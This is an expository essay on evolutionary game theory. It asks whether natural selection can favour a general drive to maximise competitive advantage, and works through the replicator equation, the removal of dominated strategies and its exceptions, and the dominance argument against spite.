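# Can natural selection favour a general drive to maximise competitive advantage?

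## What it means to maximise competitive advantage

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common in a population. A trait spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than other individuals do, whatever the absolute number. Since success under selection means doing better than others, one might expect selection eventually to produce creatures that aim to do better than others. Whether it can is a question for evolutionary game theory (the study of how competing behaviours fare in a population over generations), economics and the philosophy of biology. Much of the difficulty comes from words that everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish, including fitness, payoff, advantage and aim.

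### Selection and relative fitness

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. Darwin's example was a population of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave long-legged offspring, who do the same. Philosophers have since found unusual cases in which populations evolve without meeting these conditions or meet them without evolving, but the conditions work well enough as a first description.

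In *Evolution and Optimality* (1996), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober imagines a herd of slow zebras joined by a fast one. The fast zebra escapes predators more often than the others and leaves more offspring, which are also fast. Sober assumes that each zebra has a single parent and inherits its parent's speed, which avoids the complications of sex. The proportion of fast zebras grows each generation until no slow ones are left.

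Whether the herd is now better off depends on how lions hunt. If lions pick a zebra at random and chase it, a zebra's prospects depend only on its own speed, and average survival rises as fast zebras replace slow ones. But suppose that fast zebras kick up more dust, and that lions find herds by looking for dust clouds. Suppose also that lions prefer to chase the slower members of a herd, though they could catch either kind. Fast zebras still survive better than the slow zebras beside them, so they still take over. But every zebra does worse as fast zebras become more common, and average survival falls throughout the takeover.

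An earlier version of the story, in Sober's *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?* (1988), has deer instead of zebras and no dust. The predators chase slow deer until none are left. Then they run a little harder and catch the fast deer as easily as they used to catch the slow ones. Average survival rises for a while, then returns to its original level.

A short formula shows why the general level of survival drops out. Let p be the share of the herd that is fast, W the average number of surviving offspring per fast zebra, and W̄ the same average over the whole herd. The fast share in the next generation is then

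p′ = p × W / W̄

which is a one-generation form of the replicator equation, the standard model of selection. Say that a tenth of the herd is fast, and that fast zebras leave 1.2 surviving offspring each while slow ones leave 1.0. The herd average is 1.02, and the fast share goes from 10 per cent to about 11.8. Now let a drought halve both figures, to 0.6 and 0.5. The average falls to 0.51 and the herd shrinks by nearly half, but the fast share still goes from 10 per cent to about 11.8. Only the ratio W / W̄ matters. This ratio is *relative fitness*: reproductive success compared with the population average.

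W is an expectation, so it doesn't guarantee how any particular zebra will fare. A fast one may stumble. Sober compares two coins, one with a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and the other with a 70 per cent chance. The second coin may land heads more often than the first in ten tosses, but this is very unlikely in a thousand. For the same reason, chance affects the outcome more in a small herd than in a large one.

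In the bleakest of these cases, Sober imagines a mutant plant that leaches a poison into the soil, where it hurts plants without the trait more than plants with it. The poisoners spread until they make up the whole population, even though every plant may be worse off than before. As Sober puts it, "Selfish spitefulness will triumph." This raises the question of whether selection could also favour a creature with a settled aim of getting ahead by any means, including at its own expense. For poisoning to spread, though, the poison must do more harm to non-poisoners in general than to poisoners in general, which is different from harming one particular neighbour.

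### Games, payoffs and dominance

What an animal gets often depends on what other animals do, and biologists describe such cases with terms borrowed from game theory. A *game* is a situation in which each participant's result depends on what all of them do. A *strategy* is a rule for acting in a game, such as "fight when challenged". A *payoff* is what an individual gets from the encounter. Economists usually measure payoffs in money or satisfied preferences, but in evolutionary work "payoff" means expected offspring unless stated otherwise. An individual in an evolutionary game inherits its strategy, plays it and passes it on, so it doesn't have to choose anything.

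A payoff table lists one participant's strategies down the side and the possible behaviour of the others along the top. Sober gives the example of a driver who can spend $20 on a device that cleans a car's exhaust. The driver would gladly pay that for clean air, but one car makes almost no difference. The table below ranks the outcomes for the driver from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first two rows are Sober's. The third adds the option of pledging $20, which goes towards a device unless everybody else buys one, in which case the driver gets the money back.

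| The driver's act | Everybody else buys | Nobody else buys |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | 4 | 2 |
| Buy | 3 | 1 |
| Pledge | 4 | 1 |

Buying does worse than not buying in both columns, so it is *strictly dominated*, which means that a single alternative does better whatever the others do. The pledge does as well as not buying in the first column and worse in the second. It is *weakly dominated*, which means that it never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse. The distinction matters because a strictly dominated strategy lowers its bearer's payoff in every encounter, while a weakly dominated one lowers it only in some circumstances.

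A dominant choice does not guarantee a good result. If every driver follows the reasoning and refuses to buy, each ends up with 2, when each could have had 3. The reasoning also depends on comparing the options one column at a time, with the other drivers' behaviour held fixed. Sober imagines a law that forces all drivers to do the same thing. Only two outcomes then remain, everybody buying (worth 3) and nobody buying (worth 2), so buying is better.

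If the same numbers represent survival and reproduction instead of a driver's preferences, they describe selfish and altruistic animals living in one group. The selfish animals do better than the altruists in their group whatever the mixture, and every animal does better when there are more altruists. But selection can only act on variants that exist. As Sober remarks, nobody who models evolution expects zebras to evolve machine guns against lions. Whether an animal counts as selfish also depends on its competitors. An animal that gives one unit of benefit to each of its neighbours is an altruist among animals that give nothing, but selfish among animals that give two.

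### Two ways of wanting to do well

*Competitive advantage* is an individual's own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals, the rivals being the other participants in the encounter. For individual i among n participants, writing π for payoff,

Aᵢ = πᵢ − (sum of the rivals' payoffs) / (n − 1)

With a single rival, A is the gap between the two payoffs. An *advantage maximiser* acts, in every situation, to make A as large as possible. A *payoff maximiser* acts to make its own payoff, π, as large as possible and is indifferent to what anyone else gets.

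A payoff maximiser and an advantage maximiser can make different choices in the same situation. Suppose an animal can have 10 for itself and 10 for its rival, or 9 for itself and 4 for its rival. The payoff maximiser takes the first option because 10 is more than 9. The advantage maximiser takes the second because it would be 5 ahead instead of level. It gives up 1 to reduce its rival's payoff by 6, which biologists call spite. An advantage maximiser may also turn down a gain. If it could exchange 10 each for 12 for itself and 15 for its rival, it would refuse because it would fall 3 behind, whereas a payoff maximiser would accept.

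Very often, though, the two drives lead to the same act. Suppose two animals divide a fixed total T. If the first gets π, the second gets T − π, so the first animal's advantage is 2π − T, which rises exactly when π rises. Two hyenas pulling at one carcass will therefore look the same whichever drive they have. The drives can lead to different acts only where the participants can change the total, by creating something together or destroying it.

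The advantage maximiser is not always the nastier of the two. If it can have 12 while its rival gets 8, or 3 while its rival gets 1, it picks the first because a gap of 4 beats a gap of 2, and the rival gets 8 instead of 1. A payoff maximiser will drive a rival away from food if that is the way to get the food, but the harm is only a means, and it has no interest in the rival's hunger as such. Sober similarly points out that buyers and sellers sincerely want each other to have the goods or the cash, but only as a way to get what they want for themselves. So whether an act is kind or unkind does not settle what the agent wanted.

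### Traits, habits, drives and selection itself

Sharp teeth give an animal an advantage over blunter-toothed rivals without the animal aiming at anything. In the standard account of fitness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, variant traits confer their advantages "fortuitously". This is as true of teeth and long legs as it is of the poison of Sober's plant, which has no mind and so cannot aim at anything.

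A fixed aggressive habit is closer to a drive, because it is at least a way of behaving. An animal with such a habit might attack whatever comes near its food. The other animal's approach triggers the attack, whether the attacker will come out ahead or be mauled by a newcomer twice its size. Moths are a real example of behaviour tied to a cue. They seem to have a built-in taste for flying towards light, according to *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), an economic study of why evolution might give creatures desires other than the desire for descendants. The suggested reason is that light brings moths together, and a moth cannot work out the benefits of this contact for itself.

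An animal with a drive to maximise competitive advantage would do whatever it expected to put it furthest ahead of its competitors, and would change its behaviour when the expected result changed. It would need something in it that tracks how far ahead or behind it is and uses this to guide its behaviour, but it would not need conscious thought or a feeling of rivalry.

Sober draws a corresponding distinction for altruism. In the everyday sense, altruism depends on motive. Someone who gives a keen pianist a volume of Beethoven sonatas out of kindness is an altruist, even if the extra hours at the piano leave the pianist with fewer children. In the evolutionary sense, altruism depends only on a trait's reproductive effects compared with those of the alternative traits, so a plant that leaches insecticide into the soil can be an altruist if its neighbours benefit more than it does. The same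 distinction applies to competitiveness. A poisonous plant can outcompete its neighbours without any motive, and a person may be obsessed with beating rivals yet leave no descendants.

All of these differ from selection's own "criterion", which is only a figure of speech. Light passing from air into water follows the path that takes the least time, as Sober observes, but nobody supposes that light benefits from this. Likewise, the laws of selection operate regardless of whether they harm or benefit organisms. A trait spreads when its fitness is above the population average, but nothing in the creature that has it needs to make this comparison. A fast zebra outreproduces slow zebras by running away from lions, and need never notice how other zebras are doing. Relative fitness also compares an individual with the whole population, whereas competitive advantage compares it with its immediate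 rivals, who may be a tiny part of that population.

A general drive to maximise competitive advantage would operate in every situation, including ones that none of the animal's ancestors ever met. It would produce attack in one situation, retreat in another and perhaps help in a third. A stag that fights other stags in the mating season and ignores them for the rest of the year has a much narrower drive. An animal with the general drive would have to estimate what each possible act would bring to itself and to its rivals, which would be difficult. In a model by the economist Arthur Robson, which *Information, evolution and utility* discusses, agents have to learn from experience even which foods are most useful to them. Agents that valued only descendants would learn this badly, because they would have too small a sample to learn from. Valuing a nearer goal, such as certain nutrients, makes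 this easier. Similarly, a creature might care about territory or rank, nearer goals that often go with being ahead, without being an advantage maximiser.

The question is whether natural selection can favour a general drive to maximise competitive advantage over the simpler drive to maximise payoff. Suppose a population contains both types, offspring inherit their parent's drive, and each type faces the choice described above. The advantage maximiser gets 9 and its rival gets 4, while the payoff maximiser and its rival each get 10. The advantage maximiser therefore beats its rival by 5 but gets 1 less than the payoff maximiser. This raises the questions of which type will make up more of the next generation, whether that depends on the size of the population or on who meets whom, and whether selection could produce such a general drive in the first place.

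## How selection removes dominated traits, and when it does not

To find out which of the two drives spreads, one needs an equation for how the make-up of a population changes. The formula for Sober's zebras moved the herd forward one generation at a time. Theorists more often use a version in which births and deaths happen continuously, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, πᵢ its average payoff at the moment, and π̄ the average payoff of everybody. The *replicator equation* is

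ẋᵢ = xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄)

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. If a type makes up a tenth of the population and earns 0.5 more than average, its share is growing by 0.05 per unit of time. Payoffs may shift as the mixture of types shifts. The equation assumes that offspring have their parent's type and that the population is large enough for individual luck to average out. Where payoffs come from encounters, theorists usually assume as well that individuals meet at random.

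### The elimination proof

Suppose type i always earns at least d less than type j, whatever the rest of the population does, and both types are present at the start. Type i then dies out.

1. Divide the replicator equation by xᵢ. The left side becomes the rate of change of the natural logarithm of xᵢ, so that ln xᵢ changes at the rate πᵢ − π̄. In the same way, ln xⱼ changes at the rate πⱼ − π̄.
2. Subtract the second rate from the first. The population average cancels, and ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) changes at the rate πᵢ − πⱼ, which is at most −d.
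3. Add up the change from time 0 to time t. The logarithm of the ratio has fallen by at least dt, so xᵢ(t)/xⱼ(t) ≤ e^(−dt) × xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0).
4. Since xⱼ can never exceed 1, xᵢ(t) can't exceed the right-hand side either, and the right-hand side goes to zero.

With d = 0.1 and t = 100, the ratio of the worse type to the better one falls to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of its starting value. Even if the worse type begins with 99 per cent of the population, the two types are equally common at about t = 46, and by t = 100 the worse type has less than half of one per cent.

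The proof doesn't show that type j prospers. A third type may be driving out both, in which case i just disappears faster than j. Nor does the proof show that the population ends up better off, as the dusty zebras illustrated. It also has no term for how far a type finishes ahead of the individuals it meets. If an advantage maximiser gets 9 and its rival gets 4, the 9 counts towards the average for the maximiser's type and the 4 towards the average for the rival's type.

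If j earns more than i in every possible population, the gap between their earnings cannot shrink towards zero, so it is always at least some fixed positive d. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, shows this using a standard fact about continuous functions. The gap varies continuously with the population, and the possible populations form a closed and bounded set, so the gap has a smallest value. That value is positive because the gap is positive everywhere.

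Viossat credits the result for the replicator equation to Akin (1980) and a more general version to Nachbar (1990). Nachbar's version covers any *monotonic* process, meaning one in which a type with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate per head. This is useful when a biologist can measure food or territory but not offspring. If more food always means faster growth, no matter how much faster, a type that always gets less food than one particular alternative dies out.

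### Elimination in rounds

Samuelson and Zhang (1992) extended the result to traits that become dominated only after other traits have disappeared. The table gives the payoffs of three invented types when they meet each other.

| | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C always earns 2 less than A, so C dies out. B is not dominated at first, because it does very well against C. If c is the share of C in the population, B earns 3c − 1 more than A, which is positive as long as C makes up more than a third. In a population that is 80 per cent C, B outgrows A by 1.4 per unit of time and may seem likely to take over. But C keeps shrinking, and once its share falls below a third, B starts to lose ground to A. When C has almost vanished, B earns about 1 less than A, so B dies out too. The same reasoning can apply to any number of rounds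 of elimination.

A trait that depends on a dominated type can therefore succeed for a long time and still disappear completely. Observers who measured B's growth early on would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the population's long-term makeup.

### Missing alternatives and weak dominance

The proof assumes that both types are present at the start. If type j has never arisen, the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ is undefined and nothing displaces type i. Under the replicator equation, a population made up entirely of a dominated type never changes, although the first mutant of the better type would start to replace it. A better trait may therefore be absent in nature only because no mutation has produced it.

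Mutation can also turn the better type into the worse one. If this keeps happening, the worse type never quite disappears, even though selection still works against it. Its share settles at roughly the mutation rate divided by d, where new mutants replace the losses. With one such mutation per 100,000 births and d = 0.1, that is about one individual in 10,000.

A more serious gap is that selection may not remove a weakly dominated trait. Suppose two types, K and L, do equally well except when they meet a third type, M, when L gets 0.2 less than K. K weakly dominates L, but how fast L declines relative to K depends on how common M is. If M starts at a tenth of the population and its share falls as 0.1 × e^(−0.5t), the total fall in ln(L/K) over all future time is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04. The ratio of L to K therefore falls by only about 4 per cent, because M dies out too quickly for selection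 to remove L.

Selection favours neither drive over the other in encounters that only divide a fixed total, so both drives can remain in the population indefinitely if other kinds of encounter become rare enough, and quickly enough.

### Mixtures, generations and shared luck

In the cases so far, a single alternative did better than the trait. Game theorists also call a strategy dominated when only a *mixture* does better, meaning a rule for playing several strategies with fixed probabilities. Selection is less reliable at removing strategies that are dominated only by a mixture.

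Suppose annual plants live where wet and dry years alternate. A wet-year specialist leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and a dry-year specialist does the reverse. A generalist leaves 1.9 every year. Neither specialist beats the generalist every year, but a plant that produced half its seeds of each specialist kind would average 2 offspring every year, so the mixture strictly dominates the generalist. Over two years, however, each specialist line multiplies by 3 × 1 = 3, while the generalist line multiplies by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. The generalist takes over because there is no half-and-half plant, which would have multiplied by 2 × 2 = 4.

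The example is a simplified variant of one in Viossat's survey. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) showed more generally that selection in separate generations can preserve a trait that is dominated only by a mixture of other traits. In the continuous replicator equation the generalist would die out, because growth depends on the average payoff over time, which is 2 for the specialists and 1.9 for the generalist. When generations are separate, growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so uneven payoffs lower long-run growth.

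The size of the effect depends on how much of the plants' reproduction varies with the weather. Suppose that each plant leaves another 10 offspring regardless of the weather. Over two years, the specialists now multiply by 13 × 11 = 143 and the generalist by 11.9 × 11.9, or about 141.6, so the generalist loses. With these numbers, a little over 3 guaranteed offspring is enough for selection to eliminate the generalist again. Biologists call this guaranteed part background fitness. Viossat notes that overlap between generations has a similar effect, so long-lived animals that breed many times fit the continuous equation better than annual plants do.

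Even in continuous time, selection is guaranteed to remove dominated strategies only under a certain condition. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) covers processes in which a type's growth depends on its payoff through some fixed curve. If the curve is *convex*, meaning that each further unit of payoff adds at least as much growth as the unit before, selection removes every strategy that a mixture strictly dominates. Hofbauer and Weibull call this condition "sufficient and essentially necessary", because for any curve that breaks it they can build a game in which a dominated strategy survives. The continuous equation meets the condition if payoff means expected offspring, as it does here, because the curve is then a straight line, which counts as convex. It doesn't if payoff means food and each extra mouthful adds less to reproduction than the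 last. For separate generations, the logarithm of the number of offspring has to be convex, and even a straight line fails this test because taking the logarithm bends it downwards.

None of this lets a trait survive if it does worse than some single alternative. If one type leaves 9 offspring for every 10 that another leaves, the ratio of the first type to the second falls by a tenth each generation, and after a hundred generations it is less than 0.00003 of its starting value. An advantage maximiser is being compared with a single alternative, the payoff maximiser, so mixtures don't matter here.

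Shared luck, however, can overturn a one-to-one comparison. Bad luck that strikes individuals separately averages out in a large population, but bad weather that strikes every bearer of a trait in the same season does not. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) reviews work by Fudenberg and Harris and by Imhof on a version of the replicator equation with such shared shocks. Imhof studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting pays each player more than cooperating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 3 and 0. Defecting then gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Imhof found that defection still dies out if the variance of the shocks to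 defection exceeds the variance of the shocks to cooperation by more than twice the larger gain. In this example the difference must be more than 4, which is a lot when the payoffs run only from 0 to 5. The elimination theorem is still correct, but here defection is better only on average, and fluctuations in its payoff reduce its long-run growth.

### Cycles and the feeble twin

Economists use the replicator equation for people as well as genes. Suppose that from time to time each person meets another at random and, if the other is doing better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The shares of the strategies then follow the replicator equation exactly, so the elimination proof applies. The proof does not show that people who move towards better payoffs in other ways will always abandon dominated strategies.

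*Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) proves that, under four assumptions, a large class of selection processes does not always remove dominated traits.

- Continuity: a small change in payoffs or shares makes only a small change in how the population moves.
- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, strategies with higher payoffs tend on the whole to be the growing ones.
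- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could gain by switching alone.
- Innovation: away from equilibrium, if the best strategy available is one that nobody uses, some people take it up.

For any process that satisfies all four properties, there is a game in which a strategy strictly dominated by a single alternative survives from most starting points, even though selection is otherwise good at removing such strategies. The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation, which lacks the last two properties. Under that equation, if everybody uses the same poor strategy, there is no better one in use to copy.

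The simplest version of the construction uses rock–paper–scissors with a harsh penalty, in which a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. Under the processes that Hofbauer and Sandholm consider, the population never settles. Paper becomes common, then scissors, then rock, then paper again. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin", which is an exact copy of scissors except that its payoff is lower by a small amount d in all circumstances, so scissors strictly dominates it.

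To see why the twin survives, suppose people revise their behaviour by considering a strategy picked from a list of all four and switching to it with a probability proportional to the gain. This rule produces the Smith dynamic. Suppose also that nearly everyone plays paper and d = 0.1. A paper player gets about 0, but could get about 1 from scissors or 0.9 from the twin, so of every 19 people who leave paper, about 10 switch to scissors and 9 to the twin. Those playing the twin could still do better with scissors, but they switch slowly because the gain is only 0.1. Before many of them have switched, rock becomes the best reply and the cycle continues. The twin therefore keeps losing a few players to scissors while repeatedly gaining many from paper.

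The underlying cause is an advantage to rare types. Suppose 10 per cent of people play scissors and 1 per cent play the twin. Both receive nearly the same number of newcomers, so the twin grows about nine times as fast in proportion to its size. If people instead found their new strategy by copying somebody they met, they would come across scissors ten times as often as the twin. Nothing would then offset the twin's lower payoff, and the ratio of twin to scissors would fall steadily, as in the elimination proof.

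The penalty d does not have to be tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated the game under the Smith dynamic and under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which people compare a candidate strategy's payoff with the population's average payoff instead of with their own. The table shows how large d can be before the twin stops returning to a given share of the population.

| Share that the twin keeps reaching | Smith dynamic | Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic |
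|---|---|---|
| at least 10% | d up to 0.31 | d up to 0.14 |
| at least 5% | d up to 0.47 | d up to 0.19 |
| at least 1% | d up to 0.66 | d up to 0.22 |

The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because a player with a very low payoff will switch to it as an improvement, even when the twin's payoff is below average.

A dominated strategy can survive in this way only if the population keeps changing, because a population that settles down does so at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore needed a game that never comes to rest. For their general theorem they designed the "hypnodisk" game, whose payoffs push the population outwards when it is near the centre and inwards when it is far away. This game may seem artificial, but they argue that cycling is common enough in ordinary games, and that the fragile results are those in which selection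 eliminates dominated strategies. When they let people follow the replicator rule nine-tenths of the time and the Smith rule one-tenth of the time, the dominated twin survived in a mild version of the rock–paper–scissors game.

They also concede that nobody should be expected to knowingly play a dominated strategy, but they argue that in a large and complicated game people may not realise that a strategy is dominated.

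### Survival through imitation alone

*Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) showed that dominated strategies can survive even when people only copy each other. Whether they do depends on how people choose whom to copy. Survival therefore does not require innovation, although the previous result had made innovation seem the natural explanation.

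In the standard models, a person meets one other individual at random, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. People might instead meet several others, list the different strategies they see, and pick one from the list at random. Someone who meets one user of strategy 1, two users of strategy 2 and two users of strategy 3 would then consider each strategy with probability one third, whereas picking one of the five people at random would give strategy 1 a probability of only one fifth. Listing strategies in this way favours rare ones whenever people sometimes meet three or more others.

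A second rule gives the same kind of advantage and allows a complete calculation. Let there be two strategies, with fixed payoffs u₁ and u₂, where u₁ is larger. A person looks for somebody who behaves differently, and tries once more if the first person met turns out to use the same strategy. Having found someone different, the person copies that individual with a probability proportional to that individual's payoff. Users of strategy 1 find a user of strategy 2 with probability x₂ on the first try, and they need a second try with probability x₁, so the chance in all is x₂(1 + x₁). The flow from strategy 1 to strategy 2 is therefore x₁x₂(1 + x₁)u₂, and the flow back is x₁x₂(1 + x₂)u₁. The two are equal when

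u₂/u₁ = (1 + x₂)/(1 + x₁)

If the worse strategy's payoff is 80 per cent of the better one's, the population settles with a third of people using the worse strategy. If its payoff is two thirds as large, a fifth of people use it. It disappears only when its payoff is half as large or less. Users of the common strategy often meet others using the same strategy and look again, and this extra searching leads a steady number of them to switch to the rare one.

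The example's weakness is that people copy others without comparing payoffs, so they regularly switch to a worse strategy. If they do compare payoffs, nobody leaves the better strategy for the worse one, and when there are only two strategies the worse one dies out. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies can still survive in games that cycle. Their main case is the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin. They also find survival when the environment alternates between two conditions. In one such simulation, people compared payoffs and made up to four attempts to find someone using a different strategy. The game's other payoffs were 0 and 1, and the dominated strategy averaged about 20 per cent of the population when its handicap was 0.05 and about 10 per cent when it was 0.1.

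Rules that favour common strategies can even let a dominated strategy take over completely. This can happen if people tend to follow the majority of those they meet, the strategy starts with a clear majority, and its disadvantage is small. Unlike the dominated strategy in the feeble-twin games, it doesn't need a cycle to survive.

### Scoring payoffs by logarithms

In October 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reported a case in which a strictly dominated strategy always wins. They keep the replicator equation but change the score that drives it. The score is normally a strategy's expected payoff, calculated by multiplying its payoff against each opposing action by the probability of that action, then adding the results. They multiply each payoff by the logarithm of the probability instead.

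In the same prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 and 0 for cooperating and 5 and 1 for defecting. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, the expected payoffs are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The logarithm of one half is about −0.69, so the new scores are (3 + 0) × (−0.69), or about −2.1, for cooperating and (5 + 1) × (−0.69), or about −4.2, for defecting. Cooperation now scores higher because the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so larger payoffs give lower scores. For the same reason, a strategy that strictly dominates all the others dies out from any mixed starting point. The prisoner's dilemma therefore ends in mutual cooperation, and a game in which cooperation is the dominant choice ends in mutual defection.

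The rule comes from Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs in light of evidence. Each strategy serves as a hypothesis about how often the opponent will take each action, and its payoffs are the predicted counts. A strategy with large payoffs predicts many events, and the more events a hypothesis predicts, the less likely they are to all occur. The equation then describes one agent thinking over an encounter before acting, without any actual play or reproduction.

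This finding is consistent with the elimination proof. The logarithm of the ratio of two shares still changes at a rate equal to the difference in their scores, but the scores are no longer payoffs. How far the finding applies to actual reasoners is uncertain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave open whether any known learning algorithm behaves this way, and they warn against treating the Bayesian version as more rational. They also note that the inversion depends on omitting a factor that a full calculation of the probabilities would include. When that factor is restored, adding 20 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma breaks the inversion in some states, even though this does not change the players' incentives.

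### Genes and imitators

Whether a dominated trait can last depends a lot on how it passes from one individual to another. A gene for the feeble twin can spread only through parents who carry it, not by being picked from a list, so a rare type produces few offspring and a common type many, in proportion to their numbers. This is why the replicator equation has its form. Mertikopoulos and Viossat say of the standard imitation models, which descend from this equation, that "their rationality properties come from their biological interpretation."

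Selection sometimes favours rare types. For example, predators can learn to look for the common form of a prey animal and overlook the unusual one. But the payoff already includes the extra surviving offspring, so a trait that gains enough from being rare is not strictly dominated. For genetic inheritance, the results of Akin, Nachbar, and Samuelson and Zhang still hold, and the relevant exceptions are missing variants, weak dominance, separate generations and shared luck. The theorems about innovation and about the choice of whom to copy concern strategies that people learn from one another, as does the advantage of following a majority. The logarithmic scoring rule concerns reasoning or learning, and is no reason to expect a dominated gene to spread.

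People could inherit a competitive drive through their parents' genes or acquire it by imitating colleagues or public figures. If the drive is inherited genetically, a fixed shortfall in expected offspring is enough to remove it from a large population. A drive acquired by imitation may persist indefinitely despite the same shortfall, particularly where most people already behave that way.

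## The dominance argument, premise by premise

The dominance argument holds that selection will remove an advantage maximiser because it has fewer offspring than a payoff maximiser would have had in its place. For example, an advantage maximiser will give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce its rival's payoff by 6, which wins the encounter but leaves it with fewer offspring. The argument is reconstructed from reasoning found across work on spite and on the evolution of preferences, rather than taken from any single author.

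Animals often attack members of their own species, drive them off their land and even eat them, and the winner's gain usually explains why. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), the biologist William Hamilton asked whether the loser's loss could ever be useful in itself, so that an animal would be ready "to harm itself in order to harm another more", which he called spite. An advantage maximiser with one rival would act spitefully whenever the rival stood to lose more than the maximiser did, so a reason to doubt that selection favours spite is also a reason to doubt that selection favours the drive to maximise advantage.

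The argument has four premises.

1. In a large population whose members meet at random, harm to one rival hardly changes the average with which selection compares the harmer.
2. Other individuals do not alter their behaviour according to an individual's drive.
3. So where the two drives choose the same act, the advantage maximiser gains nothing over the payoff maximiser, and where they choose different acts, it gets a smaller payoff.
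4. Selection removes dominated traits.

*Conclusion:* selection does not favour a drive to maximise competitive advantage.

### One harmer among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 individuals would each have a payoff of 10. One gives up 1 to reduce the payoff of another, picked at random, by 5. The harmer now has 9, its victim has 5, and the other 998 still have 10. The harmer is 4 ahead of its victim, but almost 1 behind the average of the other 999, which is (998 × 10 + 5) / 999, or about 9.995.

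Suppose the habitat has room for only 1,000 adults in the next generation. An individual's expected number of surviving offspring is then its payoff divided by the population's average payoff. Before the attack, every individual could expect exactly one surviving offspring. The attack lowered the average payoff from 10 to 9.994.

| | Payoff | Expected surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmer | 9 | 0.9005 |
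| Victim | 5 | 0.5003 |
| Each of the 998 bystanders | 10 | 1.0006 |

The attack makes some room, which everybody's offspring share. This extra room raises the harmer's expected number of offspring from 0.9, what it would have been if competition had stayed the same, to 0.9005. That gain of 0.0005 is far smaller than the tenth of an offspring the harmer lost by attacking. Bystanders gain slightly more from the extra room than the harmer does, without losing any offspring to the attack.

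Economists call this a free-rider problem. Sober's driver faced the same problem when deciding whether to spend $20 on cleaner air for the whole town. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) describe harm to random victims as a kind of public good for everyone who escapes it. They trace the idea to a 1979 comment by Gordon Tullock. In their model of a well-mixed population of N individuals, the individual that does the harm gets only 1/N of the benefit of reduced competition.

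The result is the same if many individuals attack. If half the population does so, each attacker choosing one victim at random, the attackers average about 6.5 and the others about 7.5. The exact gap is 0.995 for every mixture of attackers and non-attackers. Each attacker loses 1 by attacking and gains only about 0.005 (5/999) in return, because it can't be its own victim. If everyone else attacks, an individual that refrains gets 5 while the attackers get about 4. Attacking is therefore strictly dominated, although every attacker finishes ahead of a victim that doesn't attack.

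Biologists argued over this point in the 1970s, when Verner proposed that birds might hold larger territories than they needed to keep others from breeding. Knowlton and Parker (1979) report in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* that Rothstein replied that such a trait would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and could never be evolutionarily stable. Their own calculations showed that it could be stable, but that the amount of spite would be small in a large population. Patel and colleagues reanalysed their model and got the same stable territory size, 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a is the loss to the owner from each unit of territory, so birds in a population ten times as large would take a tenth as much.

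A contest for a prize gives a similar answer. Each competitor decides how much to spend, and their chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. The blog essay *Is Stupidity Strength?* compares the Nash equilibrium bid in this contest with the evolutionarily stable bid, which is higher because overspending hurts the other competitors more than it hurts the spender. With a prize of 100 and ten competitors, the bids are 9 and 10. With 1,000 competitors, they are 0.0999 and 0.1, so the spiteful excess over the Nash bid falls from 11 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

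More recent evidence comes from *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), which models the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Spite became rarer in the model as the population grew, provided that selection was strong. The paper's explanation is that mutants can more easily invade a spiteful population when it is larger.

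### Ahead of whom?

One objection is that selection depends on relative success. A trait's growth depends on W / W̄, its bearers' success divided by the population average, so lowering the average should work as well as raising its bearers' success.

In a population of 1,000, harming a rival lowers the average payoff by only a thousandth of the harm. If everyone has 10, gaining 1 raises an individual's relative fitness by about 0.1, whereas taking 1 from a rival raises it by about 0.0001. An individual that gives up 1 to harm others would have to destroy 999 units of their payoff to break even. By contrast, an advantage maximiser facing a single rival would give up 1 to destroy anything more than 1.

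An animal that compared itself with the whole population, instead of with the rival it has met, would try to maximise its own payoff minus the average of the other 999. It would give up 1 unit of payoff to harm others only if the total damage came to more than 999 units. Such opportunities must be rare, so this animal would behave almost exactly like a payoff maximiser. Selection for relative success is therefore a reason to expect a drive barely distinguishable from payoff maximising, but no reason to expect a drive to beat whoever is nearest.

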